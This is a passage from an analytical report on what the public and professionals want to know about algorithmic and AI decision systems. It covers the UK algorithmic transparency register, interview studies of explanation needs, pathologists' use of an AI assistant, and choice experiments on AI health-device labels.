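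Participants expected journalists, researchers and charities to examine the details on their behalf and to raise the alarm if necessary. Interviewers in other studies have found people similarly willing to rely on others' judgement. Early on, when BritainThinks asked what mattered most, only 9% of the 32 respondents (three people) chose access for experts. Another 38% chose simple information for citizens about decisions that affect them, and 31% chose detailed technical information about those decisions. Some participants changed their minds while designing the notices, when they saw how much there would be to read. One pointed out that without independent scrutiny, "an untrained eye will just assume it's right".

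For this division of labour to work, several things have to happen:

1. Public bodies publish a record for every algorithm that matters.
2. They keep the records accurate, and detailed enough for an expert to find a fault.
3. Someone outside government has the skill, the time and a reason to read the right one.
4. What that person finds reaches the people affected, or an authority that can act on it.

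If any of these steps fails, the public may feel reassured by checks that nobody is making.

### The transparency standard

On 29 November 2021, the government published a standard for algorithmic transparency, now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Public bodies use its template to write a public record of each tool. According to the ministerial statement in Hansard's *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency* (2021), it made the UK one of the first countries to make progress on a national standard of this kind.

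Data in government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) describes the launch version, which closely followed the study. Tier 1 was a short explanation of how and why a body used the tool and where to find out more. Tier 2 covered ownership, the tool itself, the decision and its human oversight, the data, and the risks. The following year, officials added a separate field for performance, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022).

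One of the study's main recommendations is now largely missing from the British register. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compare that register with China's in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*. They found that during the British pilot, officials meant Tier 1 to reach affected people at or before their contact with the algorithm, possibly through personalised messages. Both tiers now appear on one searchable website. This makes the records easier for researchers to find, but a job applicant has to know that the website exists and suspect that an algorithm was involved.

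The current template, version 4, dates from May 2025. The table below lists its main fields for assurance information. The third column draws on the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), guidance written for earlier versions of the template.

| Information | Fields | What the public body should enter |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Model performance | Measures of its own choice, such as precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity), and any tests for bias |
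| Risks | Risks and mitigations; impact assessments | What could go wrong with the data, the model or its use, and what staff do about it |
| Human oversight | Senior responsible owner; human review; required training | The job title of the accountable person, and how staff check the output |
| Contestability | Appeals and review | How to challenge a decision, or why no process is necessary |

The guidance includes an invented record for a tool that allocates school places. In this example, the supplier regularly checks that the model runs without errors and meets its objectives, while the council counts how many recommendations its staff overrule and how many appeals families win. Such counts would help show whether human oversight has any effect. NICE could not find this kind of evidence for stroke software. But each body chooses its own measures, and the people who run a tool have little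 incentive to choose the ones that would make it look worst.

### Who has to publish, and who checks

The UK government made the standard mandatory for all its departments on 6 February 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* extends the requirement to arm's-length bodies (public organisations outside the departments) that deliver services or deal directly with the public. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly. For the rest of the public sector, the standard is only a recommendation. Two of the three uses that BritainThinks tested, one in a council's car park and one in a local police force, would therefore fall outside the requirement.

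Government bodies were slow to start publishing records of their algorithms. *How is AI being used in UK government*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, admitting in an interview that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough" the need for transparency about algorithms. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, puts the total at 125 in April 2026. By June, GOV.UK's index of records, *Document type*, showed 155.

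It is hard to tell how complete the register is. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, but each department identifies its own tools. The register also mixes consequential tools with routine ones. The UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* lists a benefits fraud model alongside tide predictions, a mortgage calculator and a tool that reads returned letters.

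No one outside the publishing body checks the records, either. Pi and colleagues found no legal duty to follow the standard and no formal penalty for ignoring it. They cite a House of Lords committee that called in 2022 for regular reviews of the records and some kind of penalty for missing or incomplete ones.

Pi and colleagues give an example from policing. In 2022, the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces published a register entry for DARAT, a tool to help officers grade the risk of future domestic abuse. The entry lists 46 risk factors and describes the data behind the tool, but it contains no impact assessment, only a promise to supply one before deployment. By 2025 the forces had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry. Pi and colleagues learned from an Amnesty International report that the tool was on hold. Someone who relied on the register alone would have learned a lot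 about how DARAT worked but very little about whether it was safe or in use.

Pi and colleagues did not set out to judge whether the register is effective. The government has looked at part of that question. Officials report in *Working in the open*, a Government Digital Service progress page, that in March 2026 they evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust. The page gives no results, and the evaluation would not show whether the records are complete.

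### The record for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score those requests for risk. The summary in DWP's published record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, first explains plainly what an advance is and how much a claimant can get. Participants in the BritainThinks study had asked for no jargon, but the summary then calls the tool a "supervised machine learning classifier", which means a program that learned from labelled past cases how to sort new ones. A claimant can still gather that software assesses her request before she is paid, to prevent fraud, and that a team called the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service is responsible.

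The study's participants also wanted the first tier to include a contact. Another DWP record, *Urgent Journal Messages*, describes a model that flags messages from claimants who may be at risk of harm. It lists the contact email as "N/A".

A claimant would next want to know how often the Advances model is wrong. In an answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the department said that the model is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances. This comparison doesn't give the model's error rate. Suppose it means that high-risk cases are three times as common among the requests the model flags as in the control group. If 5% of the control group were high-risk, 15% of the flagged requests would be, and the other 85% would be false alarms. If 20% of the control group were high-risk, 40% of the flagged requests would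 be false alarms.

Experts did examine this model on the public's behalf, but much of what they used came from outside the register. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* describes how the department at first withheld its fairness analysis of the model, saying that publication might help fraudsters. In April 2025 a minister told Parliament that officials were still finalising the department's records. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents that it said showed "consistent, statistically significant bias", Computer Weekly reported.

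In July 2025 the department published a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The department found minimal concerns about discrimination and decided to keep using the model but retrain it. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* highlighted the assessment's admission that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals for a human decision.

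A year later, IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, accepted the department's assurance that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. This is consistent with the higher referral rate, because a model can treat groups differently without using nationality if other facts about a claim correlate with it. The guidance on the standard asks public bodies to disclose such proxies for this reason. To check whether a model treats groups differently in this way, an expert needs the referral and error rates for each group as well as the list of inputs.

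IMA relied on data that the department shared in discussions and on a site visit, which ordinary readers of the register do not have access to. The Advances model also attracts unusual attention because it scores almost a million claims a year. Journalists and researchers might never open an equally detailed record for a tool that affects a few hundred people.

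## Interviews in which people ask their own questions

Participants in the BritainThinks study ranked categories of information that other people had written. An interviewer can instead describe an AI system, invite questions and record them. Researchers use this method to find explanation needs, which are questions about a system that a person wants answered for some purpose of their own. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in Austria this way. Halfway through, they also gave each participant a prepared list of questions.

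### Two systems and a vote

Twelve participants considered software designed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. A private company developed it for the Austrian public employment agency between 2015 and 2021, but privacy objections halted the project before the software went live. The software used logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a weight and combines them into a probability. It calculated a short-term and a long-term score from a person's age, education, nationality and other details. Counsellors would have seen the scores when choosing support for a job-seeker, and could have overruled the system if they gave a reason. Six of the participants were counsellors, and the others were looking for work or had done so in the past.

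The other 12 considered a wristband for older people that raises an alarm when the wearer falls. It also records sleep, movement and eating, so that a care organisation can monitor people remotely and plan its services. This group consisted of eight retired people, a freelancer, two care workers and a doctor.

All 24 participants had little or no experience with AI. After reading a short description of one system, they learned that they would vote on whether to introduce it, as if in a small referendum. Each then questioned the interviewer in two 15-minute rounds, and the interviewer answered aloud from public information about the system. In the first round, participants asked whatever occurred to them. In the second, they could also consult a shortened version of the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, a list of questions that users might ask about an AI system.

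The vote gave participants a reason to ask questions, but it also affected which questions they asked. Someone deciding whether to introduce a system needs to know what it is for and whether it works, while a job-seeker who has just received a low score may want to know why. Neither system had made a decision about any of the participants, so the interviews cannot show how much people want causal reasons for decisions about themselves. Participants came closest to asking for such reasons when they asked how the system would handle a particular example, sometimes their own case, but they did this only six times.

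### What the participants asked

Schmude and colleagues sorted the questions into four categories, with 69 on context, 89 on usage, 43 on data and 187 on system specifications. The table gives the numbers within each category.

| Category | Subject of the questions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Deployment process | 19 |
| | Intention behind the system | 18 |
| | Target group | 10 |
| | Consequences | 9 |
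| | Development | 9 |
| | Whether it is right to use the system | 9 |
| | Responsibility | 4 |
| Usage | How to operate it | 31 |
| | How it fits into existing organisations | 28 |
| | Effects on relations between people | 14 |
| | Costs | 8 |
| | Example cases | 6 |
| | Misuse | 2 |
| Data | Type, source, quality and safety of data | 43 |
| System specifications | Functions | 34 |
| | Features (the facts about a person that it uses) | 31 |
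| | Limitations | 23 |
| | Errors | 21 |
| | Meaning of machine-learning terms | 14 |
| | Reliability | 7 |
| | Output, learning, logic and type of algorithm | 57 |

The numbers for context add up to 78, nine more than the stated total. The nine questions about whether it is right to use the system would explain the difference. The 57 in the last row is the 187 minus the numbers for the other specifications.

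Of the stated total of 388 questions, 51 (13%) were about errors, limitations and reliability. Both groups asked about equally many of these. Participants asked how often the system makes mistakes, how precise it is and how it deals with incomplete data. A care worker wanted to know how quickly someone could tell the wristband that a supposed fall had been a false alarm.

Questions about testing and contestability are harder to count because the categories that contain them also cover other subjects. The deployment process category includes questions about how anyone would test the system and how other countries had introduced similar systems. Thirteen of its 19 questions came from the employment group. The category for the system's fit with existing organisations includes questions about correcting a decision and about who can access the data. There are 55 questions about errors, limitations,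 reliability and responsibility. Including every question about deployment and organisational fit would bring the total to 102, about a quarter of all the questions. The number that concern assurance is probably between 55 and 102.

The four questions about responsibility concerned who had made the political decision, who paid for the system, and who managed or built it. Participants raised responsibility for harm in other questions. One retiree asked who would be to blame if a person who often falls were allowed to keep walking around, which Schmude and colleagues counted as an ethical question.

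The XAI Novice Question Bank, compiled from all these questions, is a list for designers who explain AI systems to people without technical knowledge. It includes "How reliable are the predictions?" and "Who is responsible for the system's deployment?", but has no separate question about whether anyone has tested the system, who can overrule it or how to appeal. In the interviews, though, one counsellor asked what options there were for correction, and a job-seeker asked about a right of appeal. A designer who worked only from the list could miss both concerns. The categories in the BritainThinks study caused a similar problem by splitting up the evidence about assurance.

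The wording of a question doesn't always show its purpose either. A counsellor who had the list asked for the sample size of the training data. A job-seeker said, "The sample size of the data, I assume, is large enough?" A number would answer the counsellor's question as worded, but the job-seeker wanted to know whether the data were adequate, which is closer to a question about validation.

Similarly, people may ask about the causes of a result to find out whether a system is fair. Another counsellor asked what the "regional labour market" feature meant. The interviewer explained that it showed how many jobs were available in an area, but also served as a proxy for where a person lived. The counsellor called this discriminatory and later voted against the system. This was correctly counted as a question about features, but the answer mattered because of what it implied about fairness.

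### Where the prepared list came from

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, developed the XAI Question Bank at IBM. They began with the explanations that existing algorithms could produce, and worked out which questions each could answer. This gave them six types of question:

- how the system works overall;
- why it made a particular prediction;
- why it did not make a different one;
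- what would happen if the input changed;
- what would have to change to get a different result;
- what could change without affecting the result.

Liao and colleagues added three types of question, about the training data, the output and the system's performance, bringing the total to nine. They then asked 20 IBM designers and other staff who worked on AI products what users wanted to know. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types. The researchers discarded 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and sorted the remaining 24 into five new groups, including questions about how the system changes over time and what experiences other people have had with it.

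The list thus mixes what algorithms could explain with what designers remembered users asking. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not question the users themselves. Most of those users were professionals who worked with a system's output, such as doctors and supply-chain managers. People whom a system makes decisions about, such as patients or job applicants, may have different questions.

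The designers often ranked performance last, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. They usually ranked the reasons for a particular prediction near the top. This ranking surprised Liao and colleagues, but the designers' explanations make it weaker evidence against demand for assurance information. The designers thought laypeople would struggle to interpret an accuracy figure. They also worried that a system might do worse in practice than in tests, and that the discrepancy would deter users. Users have good reason to ask about such a discrepancy, but a designer who wants people to adopt a product has an interest in not drawing attention to it.

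Many of the designers said users needed to know whether the performance was good enough for a particular purpose. They also said users were interested in the limits of the training data, such as missing data and important groups that it left out. These are questions about assurance, even though they appear under data in the list.

Omissions from such a list can affect products. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) recommends that designers collect users' questions and then choose explanation techniques that answer them, a process that depends on starting with the right questions. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) describes a test of the original list with people who were using an AI system. Several needs that were not on the list came up repeatedly.

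### How the list changed the questions

The list prompted many of the questions in the largest category in the Austrian interviews. According to Schmude and colleagues, participants asked most of their questions about data, and all of their questions about reliability and the meaning of machine-learning terms, only after they had received the list. Many of the questions about terms were about words they had just read in it, such as "biases". The questions about output, learning, logic and the type of algorithm mostly repeated the list's wording.

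These groups add up to 121 questions, or 31% of the total. Participants asked 230 questions about data and specifications and 158 about context and usage, but removing the 121 reduces the first figure to 109. This correction is rough, because some of the 121 were spontaneous and the list may have prompted some of the remaining questions. Still, it makes the total of 187 poor evidence that laypeople mainly want technical details.

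Some participants sought assurance without prompting. They asked about errors and limitations in the open round, before anyone had suggested the subject, and most questions about features also came before the list. Schmude and colleagues don't say how many of the 44 questions about errors and limitations were spontaneous, so the interviews don't show how common it is for people to raise these subjects unprompted.

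A list can also help people find words for something they already care about. Participants said the list was very useful because it included subjects they had not considered. Someone who has never heard of training data won't ask about it, even if the answer would matter to them. Several participants said at the end that they were missing something important but could not say what. Schmude and colleagues call these gaps blind spots.

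Everyone in the Austrian study received the list after 15 minutes of questions, so the effect of the list cannot be separated from the effect of having more time. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, varied the order, though the study concerned personnel software at a German IT consultancy rather than an AI decision system. Half of 18 interviewees saw a list of types of explanation need from the start, and half saw it only after they had answered open questions. Two focus groups of six people followed the same two procedures.

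People who saw the list later expressed more needs, and a greater variety of them, than people who had it from the start. But their interviews also lasted longer, nearly 16 minutes on average compared with just under 12, so some of the additional needs may have come from the extra time.

Klünder also surveyed the company's employees, 277 of whom completed the questionnaire. The analysis kept 188 responses and excluded the rest, which included nonsense and answers such as "I have no needs". Excluding the "no needs" answers makes sense when comparing ways to collect needs, but it would be a serious error in a study of how many people want explanations, because that study has to count the people who want none.

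### How people voted, and what they asked when they saw a risk

The two systems in Austria received very different votes.

| | Yes | No | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: counsellors | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Employment: current or former job-seekers | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Wristband: retired people and freelancer | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wristband: care workers and doctor | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The counsellor who abstained worried about how others would use the study's results. A care worker who saw the wristband as a step towards surveillance cast the only vote against it.

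Participants rated the risks and benefits, for themselves and for society, before and after asking their questions. Nearly everyone in the wristband group saw low risk and high benefit, and the answers they received changed their ratings little. Opinions about the employment system varied widely from the start, and many shifted a lot in different directions, although the interviewer gave everyone the same information about it. One counsellor came to see more benefit because the state might save money, while another became more doubtful because the system ignored whether a person needed a new career.

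Schmude and colleagues conclude that people who see high risks ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who see low risks ask how it works in use. Most of the 18 questions about intention came from the employment group, and 30 of the 31 about operation came from the wristband group. However, each participant considered only one system, and the two differ in much more than their risk. People will ask whether they can shower with a wristband even if they think it is dangerous, a question that doesn't apply to a score on a counsellor's screen. Several participants also distrusted the employment agency itself, and one job-seeker thought the system represented the agency's interests instead of theirs. To isolate the effect of perceived risk, researchers would have to give different people different accounts of what could go wrong with the same system.

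Questions about intention matter because knowing the causes of a decision or the system's error rate doesn't answer them. A counsellor who asks what benefit society expected from the software wants to know why the agency commissioned it. An accurate system could still serve a purpose the counsellor objects to, such as cutting support for people with low scores. Schmude and colleagues point out that institutions may not publish their real motives, so an interviewer who explains those motives may only be repeating the official version.

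### More confidence without more understanding

Participants rated their understanding of the system and their confidence in their decision on five-point scales, before the questions and again after the vote. Confidence rose for nine people. Understanding rose for four, fell for six and stayed the same for the other 13 who answered both times.

One likely reason is that people had overestimated their understanding at the start. Only four of the 24 initially said they did not understand the system well, so the others had little room to improve on the scale. One participant explained a high rating by saying they had watched television programmes about AI on sleepless nights. Others realised during the conversation how much they didn't know. "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," a job-seeker said. People can therefore rate their understanding lower after learning something,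 and Schmude and colleagues suggest asking them directly how much they have learned.

Participants said little about why their confidence had risen, but several said that seeing the system in practice would make them more confident. One counsellor felt familiar with how the employment software worked but would still have needed to watch it in use to be sure. The counsellor already had an explanation of the software and wanted evidence that it worked.

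Some people instead wanted to know what the employment agency's staff, their families or people who had grown up with digital technology thought of the system. One job-seeker's "first question" to the interviewer was "Would you have said yes to this system?" Schmude and colleagues call this outsourcing understanding. They see it as a normal way to divide difficult work among people who trust one another, but warn that it can make someone too dependent on the person they ask. They suggest that civil society organisations that already help people with money and legal problems could explain AI systems too.

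When people leave it to others to understand a system, it is hard to tell from their questions what they want to know. A person who asks nothing about error rates may not care about them, or may expect a trusted adviser to have checked. The BritainThinks participants relied on journalists, researchers and charities, while the Austrian participants turned to people they knew or could talk to. Telling someone who does the latter that an expert has approved the system might help, but only if they trust the expert. A few participants had given up trying to understand, because the subject did not interest them or they thought their opinion would make no difference.

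### Pathologists meeting an AI assistant

People who will work with a system can often ask more precise questions, because they know where the work is difficult. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths and limitations, its medical point of view and what its developers had designed it to do well. They compared learning these things to getting to know a colleague they might ask for a second opinion.

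*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes these requests in more detail. Pathologists asked whether the assistant had access to a patient's medical history, and whether it tended to judge cancers as more or less severe than they would. They also wanted to know who had labelled the training images, and whether the developers had put more weight on finding every tumour or on avoiding false alarms. Some of this information is also causal, since the labels determined what the model learned to classify as cancer. But the pathologists wanted it in advance, to decide when to rely on the assistant.

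When the Google team tried to answer, they found that pathologists could not tell from standard measures such as precision and recall when to trust the assistant, because few knew how often they themselves were wrong on the same kinds of case. A more useful question was how likely a pathologist who placed a tumour in grade group 2 was to be overestimating its severity, and how likely the assistant was to do the same.

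The team compared the model with general pathologists and found that it was particularly good at distinguishing grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2. They therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the assistant's opinion carefully if it chose group 1.

This helps to explain why performance ranked low at IBM. People can want to know how well a system works and still find a performance figure unhelpful. The designers at IBM concluded that users would get little out of accuracy figures, and the pathologists did have trouble with general ones. But the pathologists repeatedly asked about performance, and they found the information useful once it applied to a decision they had to make.

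The team could not answer some questions at first. Pathologists wanted to know how well the model performed on difficult material such as crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled the images so that the team could measure this. Labelling is expensive, and the team did not do it just to answer the pathologists. They did it later, when the model had almost stopped improving, to find its weaknesses. A request for assurance information can reveal that nobody has done the relevant test.

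In a later trial, 20 pathologists graded biopsies with and without the assistant, and 17 gave feedback afterwards. When the team asked what they remembered, nine mentioned the advice about grade groups 1 and 2. With the assistant, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly on average, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without it, the nine scored 71% and the eight scored 69%, a difference small enough to be chance. This fits the idea that the advice helped people use the assistant well. However, Cai and colleagues made the comparison after the trial, and pathologists who paid more attention to the assistant might have been more likely both to remember the advice and to benefit from the predictions.

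Unlike pathologists, patients have no diagnosis of their own to compare with the assistant's, and they do not decide when to follow it. The interviews with pathologists show what information a professional needs to use a system safely, which is a reason to test and document the system, but they do not show that a patient would want the same information.

### Two biases in asking

The way researchers ask about explanations can create or hide demand for them. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a bias in each direction. The one that creates demand is the why-not mentality, in which people who are asked whether they want a particular explanation tend to say yes because it seems to have no drawbacks. Deters, Droste and Schneider (2024) warn of the same tendency among stakeholders. In use, however, an explanation takes time and attention, and it can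 cause stress or reduce trust by revealing flaws.

Open questions avoid suggesting an answer, but people have to imagine what they would want to know in a situation they may never have experienced. The resulting distortion is called hypothetical bias. Someone who has never applied for a job through an AI system may not think to ask for its error rate, and may ask questions that wouldn't matter to them as an applicant. Adding examples makes the task easier but suggests answers again, which brings back the why-not mentality.

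The Austrian interviews combined both approaches. Participants first had to imagine what they would need to know, and then got a list of ready-made questions. They were probably less likely than people filling in a questionnaire to request information just because they could, since they had to choose a question, ask it aloud and listen to the answer, all within 15 minutes. But that time was already set aside for questions, so they gave up very little by asking one more, whereas a busy patient or job applicant would have to take time from something else.

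Researchers can instead ask about real experiences. Deters and colleagues asked 66 people which three software systems they had used most recently, what had needed explaining and what they had done at that moment. The systems were everyday software, not AI that makes decisions about people. Participants described 163 needs for explanation, including 99 about how to do something with the software, 35 about its behaviour and 11 about privacy or security. The questionnaire gave examples of possible needs to jog people's memories, so it could still have suggested some answers.

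The aim was to find signs of confusion that software could detect without asking anyone, such as switching back and forth between menus or abandoning a task. Participants reported recognisable behaviour for 82 of the 99 needs about using the software, but for only one of the 11 about privacy and security. Nobody has yet tested how reliably these signs predict a need. If the pattern holds for AI decisions, software would detect someone struggling with an application form but miss someone wondering whether the system had ever been tested on people like them.

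Researchers can also provide explanations throughout a program and record which ones people open, as Deters and colleagues report doing in an earlier experiment. Opening an explanation takes some effort, so it is better evidence of people's interest than their saying in a survey that they want one. However, writing explanations for every part of a large system is impractical. The records would also understate demand for assurance information if people mainly want it available in case something goes wrong, as the BritainThinks participants did.

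## Experiments in which patients and doctors choose between AI systems

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people choose between invented options. They often have to give up one feature to get another, since the more accurate system may be the one without a doctor, whereas people in interviews can ask about error rates, oversight and causes without giving anything up. From many such choices, researchers estimate how much each feature matters to people. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 discrete choice experiments on AI in health care, more than half of which surveyed the general public.

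### How choices become weights

Suppose 100 patients choose between two labels for a medical device. The labels are identical except that label A has an extra line about approval by a regulator, and 73 patients choose A. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.0. In a logit model, the standard statistical model for such choices, this is the weight of approval. The model adds up the weights of everything on a label to give it a score, and the chance that a patient chooses A over B depends on the difference between the scores:

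chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 1.0 it is 73%.

In a second pair, label A mentions approval but reports low accuracy, while label B reports high accuracy and leaves out approval. Only 40 of 100 patients choose A. The logarithm of 40/60 is −0.4, so approval weighs 0.4 less than high accuracy, which gives high accuracy a weight of 1.4. The model can now predict a choice patients haven't made yet, between a label with both advantages and a label with neither. The first label would lead by 2.4, and about 92 patients out of 100 would choose it.

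Researchers often convert weights into percentage points, which are easier to read. If the prediction is right, patients choose the label with approval 73%, 40% and 92% of the time in the three pairs, an average of 68%, and the label without it 32% of the time. Accuracy favours each side once, so it roughly cancels out, and the effect of approval is the difference of about 37 percentage points. This is not a 37% increase, since 68 is more than twice 32.

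A weight also depends on the options the researchers offer. Accuracy will get a larger weight if it varies between 50% and 99% than if it varies between 90% and 92%. People who answer carelessly split their choices more evenly, which shrinks all their weights. For reasons like these, Zhang and colleagues compare the order of features within each study but not the size of the weights across studies.

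### Labels for a heart-monitoring watch

The experiment that comes closest to testing assurance information is from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), Zhu and colleagues wanted to know what an AI label for patients should contain. Others had already proposed "model facts" labels for clinicians, but Yoo, Stroud and colleagues note in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025) that patients had no equivalent.

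The contents of the labels came from a literature review and three earlier studies of patients and clinicians. One of these studies, *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025), was based on three online discussion groups with 42 American patients. Participants read about four AI tools for heart and hospital care, including a smartwatch and a stethoscope, and wrote what they would want to know and what they would need to trust the results. They asked who made the tool, how accurate it was, whether the tests had included people like them, and what it added to ordinary care. They also wanted regulators to oversee it and their own care team to confirm its findings. Thirty-three of the 42 thought labels were necessary, although some worried that a label would oversimplify or confuse.

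Zhu and colleagues chose eight elements that patients had linked to their trust in a device. These did not include cost or the manufacturer's name, which patients had also asked about. The invented device was a smartwatch and phone app that detects possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Each element had two versions, so there were 256 possible labels, far too many to test. A computer program selected 16 pairs of labels that would separate the effects of the elements as efficiently as possible.

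The 340 participants were volunteers from a national research registry who had seen a primary care doctor or cardiologist in the past three years. They imagined that their own provider had recommended such a device and that the two options came from the same company and did the same things. For each pair, they chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use.

| Element | What the two labels contained | Effect on trust (points) | Effect on use (points) |
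|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | Nothing, or a statement of approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Performance | Low or high accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Provider oversight | Nothing, or a statement that the patient's provider verifies results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Added value | Nothing, or the advantage over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data privacy | Sharing unless the patient opts out, or only if the patient opts in | 9.0 | 10.9 |
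| Expert endorsement | Nothing, or an endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Validation | Internal or external | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Device safety | Reactive or proactive auditing | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The abstract gives the four largest effects on trust as increases of 14.1% to 19.3%, but the results show that these are percentage points. If half the labels mentioned approval, an effect of 19.3 points means participants chose those labels about 60% of the time and the others about 40%.

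The order of the top four elements is uncertain. Approval came first for trust and fourth for use, while oversight came third for trust and first for use. The margins of error for approval and performance also overlap on both measures. The FDA, which approves such devices in the United States, paid for the study but had no part in designing it or analysing the data.

### What the pairs of labels compared

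Every label reported the device's accuracy, though the figure varied. The 16.6 points for performance therefore measure how much more people trust a better device. People would probably prefer a more accurate watch even if they did not care to see accuracy figures on labels. To measure demand for the figures, Zhu and colleagues would have needed some labels that omitted them.

Both versions of the safety element promised audits. The reactive version also promised to fix problems promptly, or something close to it, so participants were choosing between two reassurances. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that phrases such as "device will be audited" may have suggested that basic protections were in place either way. The effect of 0.1 points means that people did not care which kind of audit the company promised, but it does not show that they don't care whether anyone audits the device.

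The same problem affects validation. Internal validation usually means testing a system on patients from the same source as its training data, and external validation means testing it on patients from elsewhere. The difference matters a great deal for how well a test result carries over to a new hospital, but a person unfamiliar with the terms learns from either label only that somebody tested the device. Privacy had a larger effect than expert endorsement, even though both versions of the privacy element described some protection, so the abstract's phrase "less influential" understates the effect of privacy.

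For approval, oversight, added value and endorsement, one label had a statement and the other had nothing. This comes closer to measuring demand for information, but participants may have read a missing statement as bad news. If only one of two watches has regulatory approval on its label, a sensible patient may infer that the other isn't approved. The 19.3 points could then reflect a preference for an approved device rather than for a label that mentions approval. Three of the four largest effects came from comparisons with a missing statement, and the fourth came from comparing a good device with a worse one.

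None of the eight elements was a causal reason, so the experiment cannot show whether people would rather have assurance information than reasons. Such a label could not give reasons for a result, because patients read it before the watch has detected anything. It could at most promise that each alert will come with an explanation, for example of which heartbeats were irregular.

### Ratings of one label at a time

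In a second experiment, the same participants each rated four labels, one at a time, on five-point scales. This was more realistic, since patients usually consider one device at a time, and participants couldn't notice a missing line by comparing two labels side by side. Zhu and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where 2 means that an element doubled the odds of a higher rating and 1 means that it made no difference.

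Participants rated, among other statements, whether the label gave them all the information they needed about the device. This rating is better evidence of demand for information than a question about trust. The odds ratio was 2.05 for a statement of regulatory approval, 1.48 for provider oversight and 1.36 for added value. It was exactly 1 for high accuracy compared with low accuracy, as expected if both labels gave the same amount of information and one just described a better device. Expert endorsement had no clear effect either. Participants apparently noticed when the label left out approval or oversight, but not when it left out an endorsement. Half of them probably did the paired choices first, so some may have noticed only because they had already seen labels that included the missing information.

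A statement of added value raised the chance of use by 15.6 percentage points in the paired choices, but in the ratings it had no effect on whether people intended to use the device (odds ratio 0.99). Statements about approval (1.73), performance (1.59) and oversight (1.47) all increased intended use. Added value may matter mainly when a rival label lacks it. The analysis may also have hidden some of its effect, because Zhu and colleagues adjusted the ratings results for how credible and informative people found the label. If a statement of added value makes people more willing to use a device by making the label more credible, the adjustment removes that part of its effect.

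The effects in the paired choices varied among participants. Regulatory approval raised the chance of use by 19.9 points among people who read health information easily and by 5.8 among those who found it harder. High performance raised it by 21.4 and 7.7 points, respectively. The effects may be smaller in the second group because people with low health literacy understood the labels less well and chose less consistently, which would reduce the measured effect of every element, rather than because they care less about approval and performance. Zhang and colleagues found that only one of the 28 experiments in their review had examined differences in consistency.

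### Performance, approval and who grants it

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) ran a larger American survey, reported in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, and told respondents explicitly when approval was missing. They surveyed 3,000 adults in December 2024 and on 1 January 2025. Respondents imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a medical facility where a booth would photograph it and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. Each respondent compared six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

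The visits varied in six respects, which the researchers combined at random. Unlike the watch labels, every visit had an entry for FDA approval, either "yes" or "no".

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
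| AI about as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 7.8 |

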